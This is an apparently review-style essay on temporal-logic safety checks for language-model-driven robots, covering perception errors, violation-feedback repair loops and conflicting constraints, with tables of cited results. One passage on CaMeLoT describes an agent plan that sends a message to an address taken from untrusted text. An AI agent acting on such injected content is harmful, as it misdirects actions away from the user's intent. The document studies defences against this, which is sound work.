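Those who trust machine translation mostly cite high scores on command sets or the steady improvement of general models, while sceptics cite hard requirements and people's poor reading of formulas. A decisive test would have the best current models translate safety rules that hospitals, warehouses and laboratories already have, in their original wording. Several experts would also formalise each rule independently. If the experts disagreed, the rule would count as ambiguous, and a good system would ask for clarification instead of guessing.

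The scoring should also reflect what happens to the robot. Existing tests count a formula as wrong if it differs from the reference on any trace, so requiring a nurse unnecessarily counts as much as leaving out a prohibition. A more useful test would check a large set of safe and unsafe plans against both the reference and the model's formula, and count how many unsafe plans the model's formula accepts. Reviewers who didn't know which formulas were wrong would then look for the errors. Some would see only the sentence and the formula, while others would also see example traces. If the formulas still accepted few unsafe plans after review, a hospital could reasonably let a model draft its rules. If the remaining errors kept occurring in the same constructions, such as permissions with exceptions, the hospital could write those rules by hand and leave the rest to the model.

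## Whether the robot's propositions match the world

A formula can express exactly what the hospital meant and still lead to a wrong verdict if the automaton receives the wrong list of true propositions. Software on the robot produces that list from camera images, distance measurements and a stored map. Researchers disagree about how much a logical guarantee is worth when this software makes mistakes. Some keep the guarantee exact but conditional on correct perception, while others include perception errors in the calculation and accept a guarantee that holds only with a certain probability.

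### From a sensor reading to a truth value

Tumova and colleagues describe a labelling function, which assigns to each state the set of propositions that are true in it. This function is given in a textbook problem, so it can't be wrong, but a robot has to use recognition software instead. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that proofs of correct control rely heavily on perfect input. If the software reports only its best guess about an object, the controller treats that guess as fact.

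Suppose the hospital robot follows the six-step plan that closes the cabinet before leaving for the ward. A green light by the ward door indicates that a nurse has signed in. No nurse has signed in, but at position 4 the robot's camera picks up the reflection of a green exit sign.

| Position | Action | Actually true | Perceived as true | Sign-in rule, as monitored | Sign-in rule, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
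| 0 | (start) | none | none | waiting | waiting |
| 1 | go to the cabinet | none | none | waiting | waiting |
| 2 | open the cabinet | open | open | waiting | waiting |
| 3 | take the drug | open | open | waiting | waiting |
| 4 | close the cabinet | none | signed | free | waiting |
| 5 | go to the ward | ward | ward | free | failed |
| 6 | hand over the drug | ward, delivered | ward, delivered | free | failed |

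Every transition in the monitored column is correct for the input it received. At position 5 the camera reads the light correctly again, but the automaton never leaves the state *free*, so a single bad reading has switched the rule off for the rest of the run. The cabinet rule is much less sensitive because it depends only on whether the cabinet is closed at the end. Misreading *open* at position 3 would change nothing.

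Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, distinguish four ways a trace can be corrupted on its way to a monitor: an entry may change, disappear, appear twice or swap places with its neighbour. They developed a logic for determining which formulas are immune to which errors, and when a monitor's verdict can be trusted. Repeated entries never affect either hospital rule, though they can affect a rule that uses X. If the robot enters the ward one step before the nurse signs in, and a swap reverses the two entries, the monitor misses the violation. Such swaps happen in practice, for example in messages from the Mars Science Laboratory.

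### How propositions and the world come apart

The simplest failure occurs when the robot never detects an object. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that treats any unmeasured spot within sensor range as free space. If the sensor gets no return from an object, the robot may plan a path through it. RoboGuard takes its propositions from the map, so it would also have no formula about an undetected person for the plan to violate.

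A detected object can also get the wrong label. In simulations by Sundarsingh and colleagues, the robot had to stay 4 metres from people but only half a metre from trees. When trees partly hid a person, the map often labelled that spot "tree". If the planner relied on that label, the robot was already too close by the time it recognised the person. In a household example from *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026), a radio behind the robot's gripper causes a vision-language model to misclassify the robot as holding a book.

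Maps also go out of date. The planning system in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) records the expected effects of an action as soon as the robot has performed it, then checks them with the camera. Without the camera check, the robot's map would still show both halves of a cut lemon on the plate after one had fallen off. The map also becomes outdated when people move objects or leave a door half closed. Oloo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of problem because each needs a different response. The robot needs to look again after a perception error, make a new plan after a change in its surroundings, and recover after a failed action.

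If a predicate is vague, its definition may be the problem even when the sensors are accurate. Oloo and colleagues count two objects as "near" each other if their centres are less than a set distance apart. With a threshold of one metre, a cup at the end of a four-metre table would not be near the table. CORE, the camera-based system described earlier, uses NEAR for the object's own pixels and AROUND for the area surrounding it. A rule copied from one system to the other could therefore change meaning even if perception is accurate. "Hazardous" is harder to define because it doesn't depend on a set distance. Some of the RoboGuard tests depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

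Finally, the vocabulary may lack a proposition for an important event. If the hospital robot drops the drug in the hallway, the monitor will report nothing, even if the robot evaluates all four of its propositions correctly. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) that adding a concept such as "dropping" may require a new recognition module, with its own errors.

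### Simulators that supply the facts

Many of the best safety figures come from experiments that did not test whether the robot's propositions matched the world. The Safety Chip took its truth values from the simulator, and most of the RoboGuard results come from maps the researchers supplied. Only RoboGuard's physical robot built its own map. Its perfect record shows that the map was good enough for those trials, but the trials did not measure how many map errors the system could tolerate.

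Ravichandran and colleagues list this problem first among RoboGuard's limitations. They write that a "severely compromised world model would induce safety failures", and that separate safeguards for perception must address this.

In the CORE experiments, the system had to interpret camera images both in simulation and on a real robot, so the results give some idea of what changes on the robot. The system succeeded in 95.0% of 60 simulated runs and 86.6% of 30 runs on a Spot robot. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute one of the three failures in simulation and three of the four on the robot to grounding, meaning that the system put a constraint in the wrong place or misidentified an object. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference, but more grounding failures would be expected on the robot, because the real camera's depth measurements were noisy and sparse, and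 the researchers had to smooth them with a second model.

### How often a wrong reading gives a wrong verdict

Suppose a robot reads ten propositions at each of 20 steps, and each reading is correct 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all 200 readings are correct is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

So about 18% of runs contain at least one error. At 99% accuracy per reading, only 13% of runs would be free of errors.

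The probability of a wrong verdict is lower than these figures, because most errors don't change the verdict. Suppose the nurse never signs in and the robot tries to enter the ward at the fifteenth reading. The monitor wrongly approves the entry only if it misreads *signed* in at least one of those 15 readings. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999¹⁵, or about 1.5%, far below 18%. For the cabinet rule, only the final reading of *open* matters, so the probability of a wrong verdict is 0.1%.

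Real errors aren't independent. A reflection that causes one camera error will probably cause another a second later. At the same accuracy per reading, correlated errors make the sign-in rule safer. If the camera were either right throughout a run or wrong throughout, the chance of a false approval would be 0.1% instead of 1.5%. But correlation also removes most of the benefit of checking again. A monitor that required three positive readings in a row would almost never fail if errors were independent, but it would still fail 0.1% of the time if they always occurred together.

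A single accuracy figure can hide a high error rate in the state that matters. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) estimates errors separately for each true state. A vision network read one variable correctly only 67.5% of the time when its true value was zero, but misread it as zero only 4.3% of the time when its true value was one. For the hospital, the important error is the robot seeing a sign-in when there is none. A test in which the nurse has nearly always signed in could miss this error.

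In simulations by Sundarsingh and colleagues, a planner that used the most likely label for every spot had an entirely correct map in only 10.2% of runs, yet it reached its goal safely in 65.6%. Most of the wrong labels were evidently harmless. But about a third of the missions failed, which is far too many for a robot that works near people.

### Planning with several possible worlds

One remedy is belief-space planning, in which the robot plans using its belief, a probability for each possible state of the world, instead of treating its best guess as fact. Rules can then refer to this belief. For example, the hospital could replace ¬ward W signed with a rule that the robot must stay out of the ward until the probability of *signed* is at least 0.99.

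Tumova and colleagues give an example in which a robot must stay in one area until it knows its position well enough, and must move slowly whenever it is unsure. In another example, the robot measures its position well in bright areas and badly in dark ones. Maximising the robustness of the rule leads the robot to move towards the light, because better measurements widen the safety margin. This approach needs a model of how the sensors err and takes a lot of computation, especially when planning for LTL with hidden states. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) presents a planner that starts with probabilities for each region's label, some of which may be badly wrong. It replans as the robot discovers the true labels, whereas an earlier method solved the whole problem once before the mission.

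Azran and colleagues get the probabilities from a vision-language model. Their system queries the model about each fact, such as whether the cabinet is open, and compares the probabilities of the answers "true" and "false". If the most likely answer is that the model can't tell, the belief doesn't change. Otherwise, the system multiplies the old odds by the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false". Starting from even odds, three readings that each give 70% to "true" and 30% to "false" lead to odds of (0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7, or a probability of 93%.

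The planner then selects states, from most to least likely, until their total probability passes a chosen threshold, and looks for one plan that works in all of them. For example, if a missing bowl may be inside a closed cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet first. With GPT-4.1, the planner solved 87% of the simple household tasks in a simulator, 57% of the medium ones and 67% of the hard ones. A planner that accepted a single reading of each fact solved 40%, 21% and 0%. These percentages are consistent with a total of as few as 38 tasks, and they measure whether the robot reached its goal, not whether it broke safety rules. The goals were written in PDDL, without temporal logic.

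For a permission such as the sign-in rule, often no plan works in every likely state. If the nurse may not have signed in, the robot's only safe course is to stay outside and keep looking.

Azran and colleagues prove that looking repeatedly is eventually enough to establish the facts if the model is "weakly calibrated", meaning that whenever a fact is visible, the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one by at least a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.4, the correct answer gets at least 70%, and six looks raise the belief in it above 99%. The proof also requires that the facts don't change between looks and that each one is visible often enough.

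The condition doesn't require perfect accuracy, but the model has to favor the correct answer on every view, not just on average. Suppose the robot isn't holding the book, but the radio behind the gripper leads the model to give "holding the book" a probability of 70% from every angle. After six views, the robot will be more than 99% sure that it is holding the book.

Oloo and colleagues therefore have the robot move. Their system queries a vision-language model with several wordings of the same question and takes the majority answer. If the answers disagree, or the model rates the view as inadequate, the model suggests a direction, such as closer or to the left, and the robot looks again from there. A new angle should help more than a new wording, since every wording refers to the same misleading image. In 100 trials on a real robot, the complete system finished 88% of its tasks, compared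 with 76% and 69% for two other systems. The systems also differ in ways other than how they look at the scene, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of active perception alone. When the robot has used up its allowed views, the system accepts the latest majority answer. For the sign-in rule, a hospital would want an unresolved question to count as "not signed in" instead.

### Keeping every label that could be right

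The probabilities in a robot's map are often not true probabilities. A label with 95% confidence may be right much less often than that. Sundarsingh and colleagues correct for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to decide how cautious to be. (Other researchers apply it to the planner's choice of actions.)

The planner decides which labels to take seriously using a cut-off, which comes from running the mapping software in 50 simulated environments where every label was known. The worst error in each environment was the lowest probability the map ever gave to a true label, and the cut-off is calculated from these 50 values. In a new environment, the planner keeps every label whose probability is above the cut-off and has the robot stay at the largest safety distance any of them requires. For example, if the cut-off is 5% and the map gives a spot 90% for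 "tree" and 7% for "person", both labels count, and the robot stays 4 metres away, the larger of their two safety distances. If this leaves no path to the goal, the robot explores until the map is clearer.

| Planner | Target | True label always among those kept | Goal reached safely | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely label only | none | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |
| Map's own probabilities | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
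| Map's own probabilities | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Conformal prediction | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Conformal prediction | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |

The conformal planner came close to its target for the labels and exceeded it for the missions, since a missing label often doesn't make a mission fail. But its path was about 50% longer than that of the planner that treated the map as correct.

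This is probably the clearest example of a guarantee that holds despite imperfect perception, but it covers only some of the failures described above. It handles wrong labels, and it assumes that the robot gets a measurement from every object in range, that nothing in the environment changes, and that new environments resemble those used for calibration. When the researchers changed the number and position of the trees and simulated dawn and dusk, the rate for the labels fell to 80.3%, below the 90% target, although 93.4% of missions still succeeded. The rules involve only reaching a goal and keeping distances, so the experiment doesn't test errors in the order of events.

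### Propositions defined by example images

Kapoor and colleagues remove the recognition module. In their Embedding Temporal Logic, an engineer defines a proposition with one or more example images. A vision network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. The proposition is true when the embedding of the current camera image is close enough to that of one of the examples. The temporal operators work much as they do in LTL.

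In one example, pictures of a robot arm without an object define "not grasped", and a camera image counts as "not grasped" if its distance from those pictures is within a threshold of 0.409. Four successive images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the rule that the arm must never grasp the object holds for the first three and fails at the fourth, when the arm does grasp it.

The monitor's threshold affects how often it misses events and how often it raises false alarms. On a simulated driving task, the threshold with the best overall balance detected 83% of the moments when the robot was at its goal, and 87% of its detections were right. A threshold set by conformal prediction detected 93% of those moments, but only 79% of its detections were right. Kapoor and colleagues recommend the conformal threshold for safety, because missing an event is usually worse than a false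 alarm. That threshold suits a proposition such as "a person is in the way", but it would be the wrong choice for *signed*, which gives permission, because every false detection could let the robot into the ward.

On five recordings of real robot arms, the method scored 0.81 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed events and false detections. Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model from 2024, scored 0.39. The method also got the order of the stages right in four of the five recordings. It makes it easy to add new propositions, which helps with concepts that are missing from the vocabulary or hard to define in words. But its accuracy is far below the 99.9% in the calculation above, and it works badly when the network represents different situations in similar ways. A person also can't easily find out why two images count as close, so a reviewer could approve the formula without being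 able to judge its propositions.

### CORE's bound on missed hazards

CORE's guarantee concerns hazards the robot fails to notice. Ravichandran and colleagues assume that the probability of detecting a hazard depends on where it is relative to the robot. They calculate how many observations the robot needs, as it moves, to keep the chance of ever entering an undetected unsafe area below a chosen limit.

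The difficulty is again that errors repeat. On 100 test images, CORE's vision-language model predicted the unsafe areas correctly 85% of the time. If each look were independent, three looks would miss a hazard only 0.3% of the time, but if the model always misses the same kind of hazard, three looks would still miss 15% of the time. To account for this, Ravichandran and colleagues reserve a third of the permitted risk for situations in which the model can't be relied on at all, and use a cautious detection probability for the rest.

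Each look takes about 4 seconds, so the number of looks the robot gets depends on its speed. The calculation is based on 4 metres being safe at the start. At one metre per second, the robot would cover that distance in the time of a single look. At a quarter of that speed, it would get about four looks. In two simulated runs, the model identified the hazard too late to prevent unsafe behaviour.

Under these assumptions, the researchers guaranteed that at least 90% of journeys would be safe. In simulation, CORE handled 28 of 30 unsafe tasks correctly, which is consistent with 90% but also with a true rate below 80%. On the physical robot, it handled 13 of 15. The guarantee holds only if the detection probability is cautious enough, and 100 images are little evidence of that in a building the robot has never seen. A 90% safety rate would also be too low for most hospitals.

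### Comparing the perceived trace with the true one

Badithela and colleagues use recognition errors to calculate the probability that a temporal-logic rule holds. They start with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the software reports each label for each true one. The controller determines the robot's next move for every possible report. Combining the table with the controller gives the probability of each sequence of moves, and a standard program then calculates how likely the rule is to hold. In their example, a car must stop for a pedestrian on the pavement but must not stop if there is none. Tuning the software to miss as few pedestrians as possible causes needless stops, which break the second rule. The method assumes that the object doesn't change and that each report is drawn independently from the table, so it leaves out errors that persist from one report to the next.

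A direct test would avoid this assumption. Researchers would run the robot in a real ward and record the facts independently, for instance from the hospital's sign-in log, sensors on the cabinet door and fixed cameras. They would then run the same automaton on the perceived trace and the true one, and count the runs in which the perceived trace gives "satisfied" but the true trace gives "violated". People would also have to review the recordings for harm that no proposition describes, because neither trace would show it.

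The runs would need to include enough situations where the robot's task conflicts with a rule, such as a delivery to a ward where nobody has signed in. About 300 such runs without a false approval would show, at 95% confidence, that the false approval rate is below 1%. If the rate stayed that low when the lighting, staff and furniture changed, a guarantee that assumes correct perception would hold nearly as well in practice as on paper. If false approvals were common but came mostly from one proposition, the hospital could get that proposition's value from another source. For example, the sign-in is already in the hospital's computer system, so the robot doesn't need to read it from a light.

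## Whether reporting a violation repairs the plan

Even with the right formula and accurate propositions, a checker can only reject a bad plan. Most systems leave the repair to the language model, which receives a message about the violation and tries again. Researchers disagree about whether models use the message or would do just as well without it.

### The repair loop

The systems differ in detail, but most follow the same steps:

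1. The language model proposes a plan or the next action.
2. A program checks the proposal against the formula. If it passes, the loop ends.
3. If it fails, the program extracts a counterexample, such as the steps that lead the automaton into *failed*.
4. The program or another language model turns the counterexample into a message.
5. The message goes into the prompt and the loop returns to step 1, unless it has used up a fixed number of tries.

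*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) traces the idea to counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, an older method in which one algorithm writes candidate programs and another looks for inputs that make them fail. AutoTAMP used a similar loop to correct its translations.

An accepted plan satisfies the formula, regardless of how good the violation messages were. But the loop may run out of tries even when such a plan exists, and if the rules conflict, more tries won't help because no plan can satisfy them all.

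Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of passing, independently of the others. Five attempts without any feedback then succeed with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

If a message raises the chance of success to 50% on every attempt after the first, the loop succeeds 96% of the time. If the model instead repeats much of its rejected plan and the chance drops to 10%, the loop succeeds only 54% of the time. A message is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the next attempt more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt, which already has a fair chance of success.

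The same loop can be used for software agents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts an agent's plan from Python into a state machine and checks it before the agent uses any tools. In one example, the plan sends a message to an address taken from untrusted text. The model checker returns the path to that step, and a program turns the path into a repair prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues switched off this kind of repair in their main test, which therefore doesn't show how often the repair works.

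### Four messages in one book delivery

Yang and colleagues argue that blocking an action is not enough, because the model is then likely to choose a similar one. On the physical robot, they also set GPT-4 to always pick its most probable output, so an unchanged prompt would have produced much the same action after a rejection.

A second call to GPT-4 produces the explanation that the Safety Chip adds to the planner's prompt. That call includes the rules in English, the rejected action, and the truth values before and after the action. For example, when the robot tries to enter the bathroom too early, the truth values show that *agent_at(bathroom)* would become true while *agent_at(livingroom)* was still false.

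In the ten-rule book delivery described earlier, the checker rejected four proposals.

| Rejected proposal | Message, in short | What the planner wrote next |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the bedside table | The robot has not been to the bookshelf | Bookshelf first, then the bedside table |
| Grab the book | The coffee machine is not on | Touch the coffee machine, return for the book and shelve it |
| Stop | The robot must still visit the television and put mail on the office table | Fetch the mail, put it on the office table and visit the television |
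| Stop | The robot has been in the hallway and must still visit the statue | Visit the statue and stop |

The accepted plan has 17 actions, while the worked example in the prompt has five. If the robot had already crossed the hallway when it first tried to stop, the third message was incomplete, and listing every outstanding obligation would have saved a round.

The planner had not received the ten rules at the start, so it learned about them only from the error messages. It was very unlikely to visit a statue by chance. The run shows that GPT-4 could act on a rule once it was told about it. It does not show that error messages work better than putting all the rules in the prompt and allowing several attempts, because the version with the rules in its prompt had no checker and so could not retry after a violation.

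### From a bare rejection to a counterstrategy

These systems' messages range from a plain "no" to an analysis of everything that could go wrong. Suppose the hospital robot plans to enter the ward when no nurse has signed in.

| Kind of feedback | Example | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection | "This plan is not acceptable." | T³ Planner, which also returns the failed plan |
| Violated rule | "Do not enter the ward before a nurse has signed in." | LogicGuard |
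| Failing step and state change | "Step 4 makes *ward* true while *signed* is false." | Safety Chip |
| Counterstrategy | "If no nurse ever comes, the robot can never deliver the drug." | INPROVF, in shortened form |

*T³ Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) divides motion planning into three stages. A language model first lists the places to visit, then gives each a time, and finally writes a program that steers the robot. After each stage, a checker computes the robustness of a signal temporal logic (STL) formula. If the result is negative, meaning the output violates the formula, the model receives its failed output and has to work out the mistake itself.

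With GPT-4o, T³ Planner succeeded on 84% to 92% of instructions in three simulated settings, compared with 50% to 61% for AutoTAMP. The feedback loop probably explains little of this difference. Most of AutoTAMP's failures were translation errors, whereas people had checked the formulas that T³ Planner used. The models also usually succeeded on their first call. When Li and Zhao removed the formula from GPT-4o's prompt, success in a setting with locked doors and keys fell from 96% to 22%, but they did not test the system without the feedback.

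In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), the planner receives the rule it has broken and chooses another action. A second model reviews failed runs and writes new rules in LTL. Most of these rules prevent wasted effort. In Minecraft, for example, one rule forbids making a wooden pickaxe when the robot already has one.

On 100 household tasks, this raised the completion rate from 47% to 72%. However, the system reviewed and retried failed tasks up to twice, while the planner without it apparently had only one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 47% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 85% of the time without any new rules. The attempts were far from independent, because some tasks are harder than others and the model's settings allowed little randomness. Still, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the rules from that of retrying.

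*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison. Its robots follow controllers synthesised from temporal logic, which are correct only while certain assumptions about the surroundings hold. In one example, a robot carries a full cup towards a place where empty cups are forbidden. One assumption is that the cup can become empty only on a table, but the cup empties on the way. The robot then needs a new skill, such as driving back to where it came from.

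OpenAI's o1-preview proposes the skill, and a synthesis program tests whether the robot can now meet its specification. If it can't, the program computes a counterstrategy, which describes how the environment can keep the robot from meeting the specification whatever the robot does. A counterstrategy is a large automaton, so another program reduces it to a sentence. The sentence either names a constraint that the new skill breaks, such as not driving into a cone, or lists the goals the robot still can't reach.

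The researchers tried 12 violated assumptions three times each, with at most five rounds of feedback. The full system repaired 35 of the 36 cases. With the same limit on attempts but no feedback from the analysis, it repaired 26. This is the best evidence from robotics that feedback does more than provide extra attempts, although 12 problems are a small sample. Describing the robot's controller and surroundings in formal notation instead of plain English had a larger effect than removing the feedback, with only 20 cases repaired.

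### Comparisons that hold the number of attempts fixed

The best-known case against detailed feedback comes from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 problems of each kind. In the feedback conditions, a reliable program checked each answer, and GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, with all its earlier answers in the prompt. In the resampling conditions, GPT-4 received the original prompt every time, and the program picked out any correct answer.

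| Problem | One attempt | Bare rejection | First error named | All errors named | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (Blocksworld) | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| The same with misleading names (Mystery Blocksworld) | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| Colouring a network | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |

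Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. This fits the last three rows of the table but not the first, Blocksworld, which is the problem that most resembles robot planning. There, naming the first error led to 27 more solved problems than a bare rejection and 19 more than 15 fresh attempts.

Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure as Blocksworld, but its actions have names like "succumb". The message "you cannot pick up a block that has another on top" suggests an obvious fix, while the equivalent message about succumbing does not. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 did poorly in Mystery Blocksworld when given a validator's error messages. Feedback may therefore help most when ordinary knowledge suggests how to fix the fault. That would be encouraging for hospital robots, but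 less so for rules about an unfamiliar machine.

In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) reached a similar conclusion with models newer than GPT-4. They tested Qwen3.6-27B and a smaller specialised model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on difficult mathematical proofs and checked the results with the proof checker Lean. They started each test from a failed proof and varied what the next prompt contained. The table gives the number of problems each model solved in four attempts.

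| Contents of the prompt | Qwen (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with the failed proof and a similar error from another problem | 27 | 12 |
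| The same, with the error message only | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with only a similar error from another problem | 47 | 32 |

When its failed proof was in the prompt, Qwen found 13 more solutions with the right error message than with the wrong one, so it clearly used the message. But the message only made up for the harm from including the failed proof, and Qwen solved slightly more problems when it started afresh. Copying may explain the harm. When the prompt contained the model's own failed proof, Qwen reproduced it exactly in 17% of attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 61%. When Li and Li substituted another theorem's failed proof, the rate fell to less than 2% for both models.

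The models then continued for up to 64 attempts on 11 problems each. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when the prompt included earlier proofs and error messages, and in 62.8% when it started fresh each time. With so few problems, that gap could be due to chance, but DeepSeek-Prover's was much larger, at 24.5% with repair and 75.3% with fresh attempts. Repair prompts were also far longer, averaging over 9,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 150 for fresh ones.

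This result comes from proofs rather than robot plans, and from two fairly small models working without extended reasoning. It still raises a concern about systems like T³ Planner, which return the failed output without a diagnosis, because that combination gave Qwen its lowest score. *VerifiAgent* (2025) also found that models did better when they used feedback to write a new solution than when they edited the failed one.

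A message seems to help when it contains a fact that the model lacks and can act on. Most of Qwen's gain from the right message came from proofs written in an obsolete version of Lean, where the error pointed to the outdated syntax. DeepSeek-Prover's errors often involved names that had changed since its training. An "unknown name" error doesn't supply the new name, which may be why that model gained nothing. The Safety Chip's messages did supply missing facts, because they contained rules that the planner had never seen.

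Pereira and colleagues get good results from very specific error messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a Python function that estimates how far a state in a planning problem is from the goal. With a good function, some next step always lowers the estimate, so a robot can reach the goal by repeatedly choosing such a step. When a function fails, the message gives the exact state where the robot would get stuck, with the estimates for that state and every possible next state.

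The loop produced a function that passed all the training problems after an average of 3.4 candidates. An earlier method always generates 25 candidates and keeps the best, even if it finds a good one early, so the sevenfold difference overstates the benefit of feedback. On 900 new problems, the functions from the loop solved an average of 623 by going straight downhill. The average fell to 412 when the message contained only the name of the unsolved problem and the amount of search the planner had done. That prompt also no longer asked for a function that works downhill, so the drop reflects both the changed goal and the less informative feedback.

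These prompts contained every earlier failed function, and Gemini still improved on them. A larger model may be less prone to copying its mistakes, though Pereira and colleagues didn't test prompts without the old functions. Feedback can also reduce the number of tokens needed per verified program. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), which concerns tools for numerical simulation, prompts with full measurements of earlier programs led to 85 verified programs per million tokens, compared with 46 for prompts with only the structure of earlier programs and 38 for prompts without earlier programs.

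### How the loop goes wrong

A model can alternate between two violations. Suppose a hospital robot with one gripper takes the drug and heads for the ward, and the checker rejects this plan because the cabinet is open. The model then has the robot close the cabinet with the drug still in its gripper, which another rule forbids. If the prompt contains only the latest message, the model may go back to its first plan. The robot could satisfy both rules by putting the drug on a tray, closing the cabinet and picking the drug up again. Keeping all the checker's messages in the prompt makes this plan easier to find, though Li and Li's results suggest leaving out the failed plans themselves. A program can also reject exact repeats of failed plans without calling the model.

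Gokhale and colleagues get out of such loops by deleting any rule that the planner breaks too many times. This is reasonable for a rule against making a second pickaxe. But if the sign-in rule were deleted this way, the robot could enter the ward after enough failed attempts, so a hospital would have to exempt its safety rules from deletion.

Repeated rejections can also lead the model to abandon the task, since an empty plan would satisfy all ten rules for the book delivery. GPT-4 rarely did this in the Safety Chip experiments. The obvious remedy is to add the goal to the formula, as INPROVF does. In CaMeLoT, a language model extracts the required actions from the user's request and a program turns them into formulas. For 85 of 97 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the required actions that change something, such as sending a message. In the other 12, the check could have required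 the wrong thing or missed part of the task.

Some violation messages give the wrong cause. In experiments by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 judged its own network colourings, cited links that didn't exist and rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. Accuracy was 2% with this self-criticism, compared with 16% for a single attempt. The Safety Chip avoids such false rejections by using the automaton to detect violations, but GPT-4's explanation could still name the wrong rule. INPROVF reduces this risk by filling sentence templates with results from the formal analysis.

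An accurate report of a violation can still mislead the planner if the formula or the model of the plan is wrong. In the RoboGuard test where a mistaken formula forbade turning off the oven, a clear message would have led the planner to leave it on. CaMeLoT assumes that each loop or branch condition could be either true or false, so its counterexample may describe a path that the program can never take. In that case, the agent has to repair a plan that was already safe.

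Delay matters little before the robot sets off, but it can be dangerous once the robot is moving. INPROVF took an average of 92 seconds in its smallest setting. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 46 metres in that time, so it has to stop and wait. Stopping is also hazardous if the robot is blocking a fire door or is a drone with a low battery. People may move while the model is writing, so a program should check the repaired plan against the latest sensor readings before the robot continues.

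### An experiment that would settle the dispute

The design used by Li and Li would suit robot plans. Researchers would collect rejected plans for realistic tasks, with expert-reviewed formulas that included the goal. Several of the best current models would then try again under six conditions: a fresh attempt, a bare rejection, the violated rule, the failing step with its state change, a full counterexample, and a plausible message from a different task. Every prompt would contain all the rules, so that no message could help merely by revealing one. Researchers would run each condition with and without the failed plan in the prompt.

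The comparison should be made three times, once with equal numbers of attempts, once with equal amounts of text and once with equal time. Some tasks should use unfamiliar names, as in Mystery Blocksworld, to test whether the model needs common sense to use the message. Others should begin halfway through a job, with the cabinet already open, because a moving robot can't start over.

If models did better with the right message than with either the wrong one or a fresh attempt, they would be repairing their plans. If they did better only than with the wrong message, they would be using the message but doing no better than with a fresh attempt, as Qwen did with its proofs. A hospital could then drop the explanations and request several fresh plans at once. This would also shorten the wait, since a repair loop must finish each attempt before starting the next.

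## Constraints that conflict or cannot be met

When no plan satisfies every requirement, the robot has to refuse, ask someone, relax a requirement or do only part of the task, and researchers disagree about which is best. The Safety Chip aborts, RoboGuard applies only its safety formulas, and other systems search for the plan that breaks the least important requirement. Researchers disagree partly because a task can be impossible for different reasons, which call for different responses.

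### Three kinds of impossible task

Suppose the hospital adds a proposition *opens*, which is true when the robot opens the cabinet. A security rule forbids this, G ¬opens, but a stocktaking rule requires it at least once in every run, F opens. No trace satisfies both rules, so together they are unsatisfiable. A program can prove this by constructing the automaton for both rules and finding that no path leads to an accepting state. The test needs no information about the building, and the hospital could run it before buying a robot.

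A user's instruction can also conflict with rules that are consistent with each other. Suppose one rule closes the ward because of an infection (G ¬ward), and a user sends the robot there (F ward). The rules alone are satisfiable, since a robot that never moves obeys them. The contradiction appears only when the program adds the instruction as another formula. The Safety Chip's formula leaves out the instruction, so testing that formula would miss the conflict.

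Finally, suppose the security rule applies and the user asks for a drug that is inside the cabinet. The formula G ¬opens ∧ F delivered is satisfiable, because the logic allows a trace in which nobody touches the cabinet and *delivered* becomes true. The task is still infeasible, because the robot can't deliver the drug without opening the cabinet. Detecting this requires a world model that includes where the drug is and what the robot must do to get it.

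| Conflict | Test of the rules alone | Test of the rules and the instruction | Search with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules contradict each other | detects it | detects it | detects it |
| A rule contradicts the instruction | misses it | detects it | detects it |
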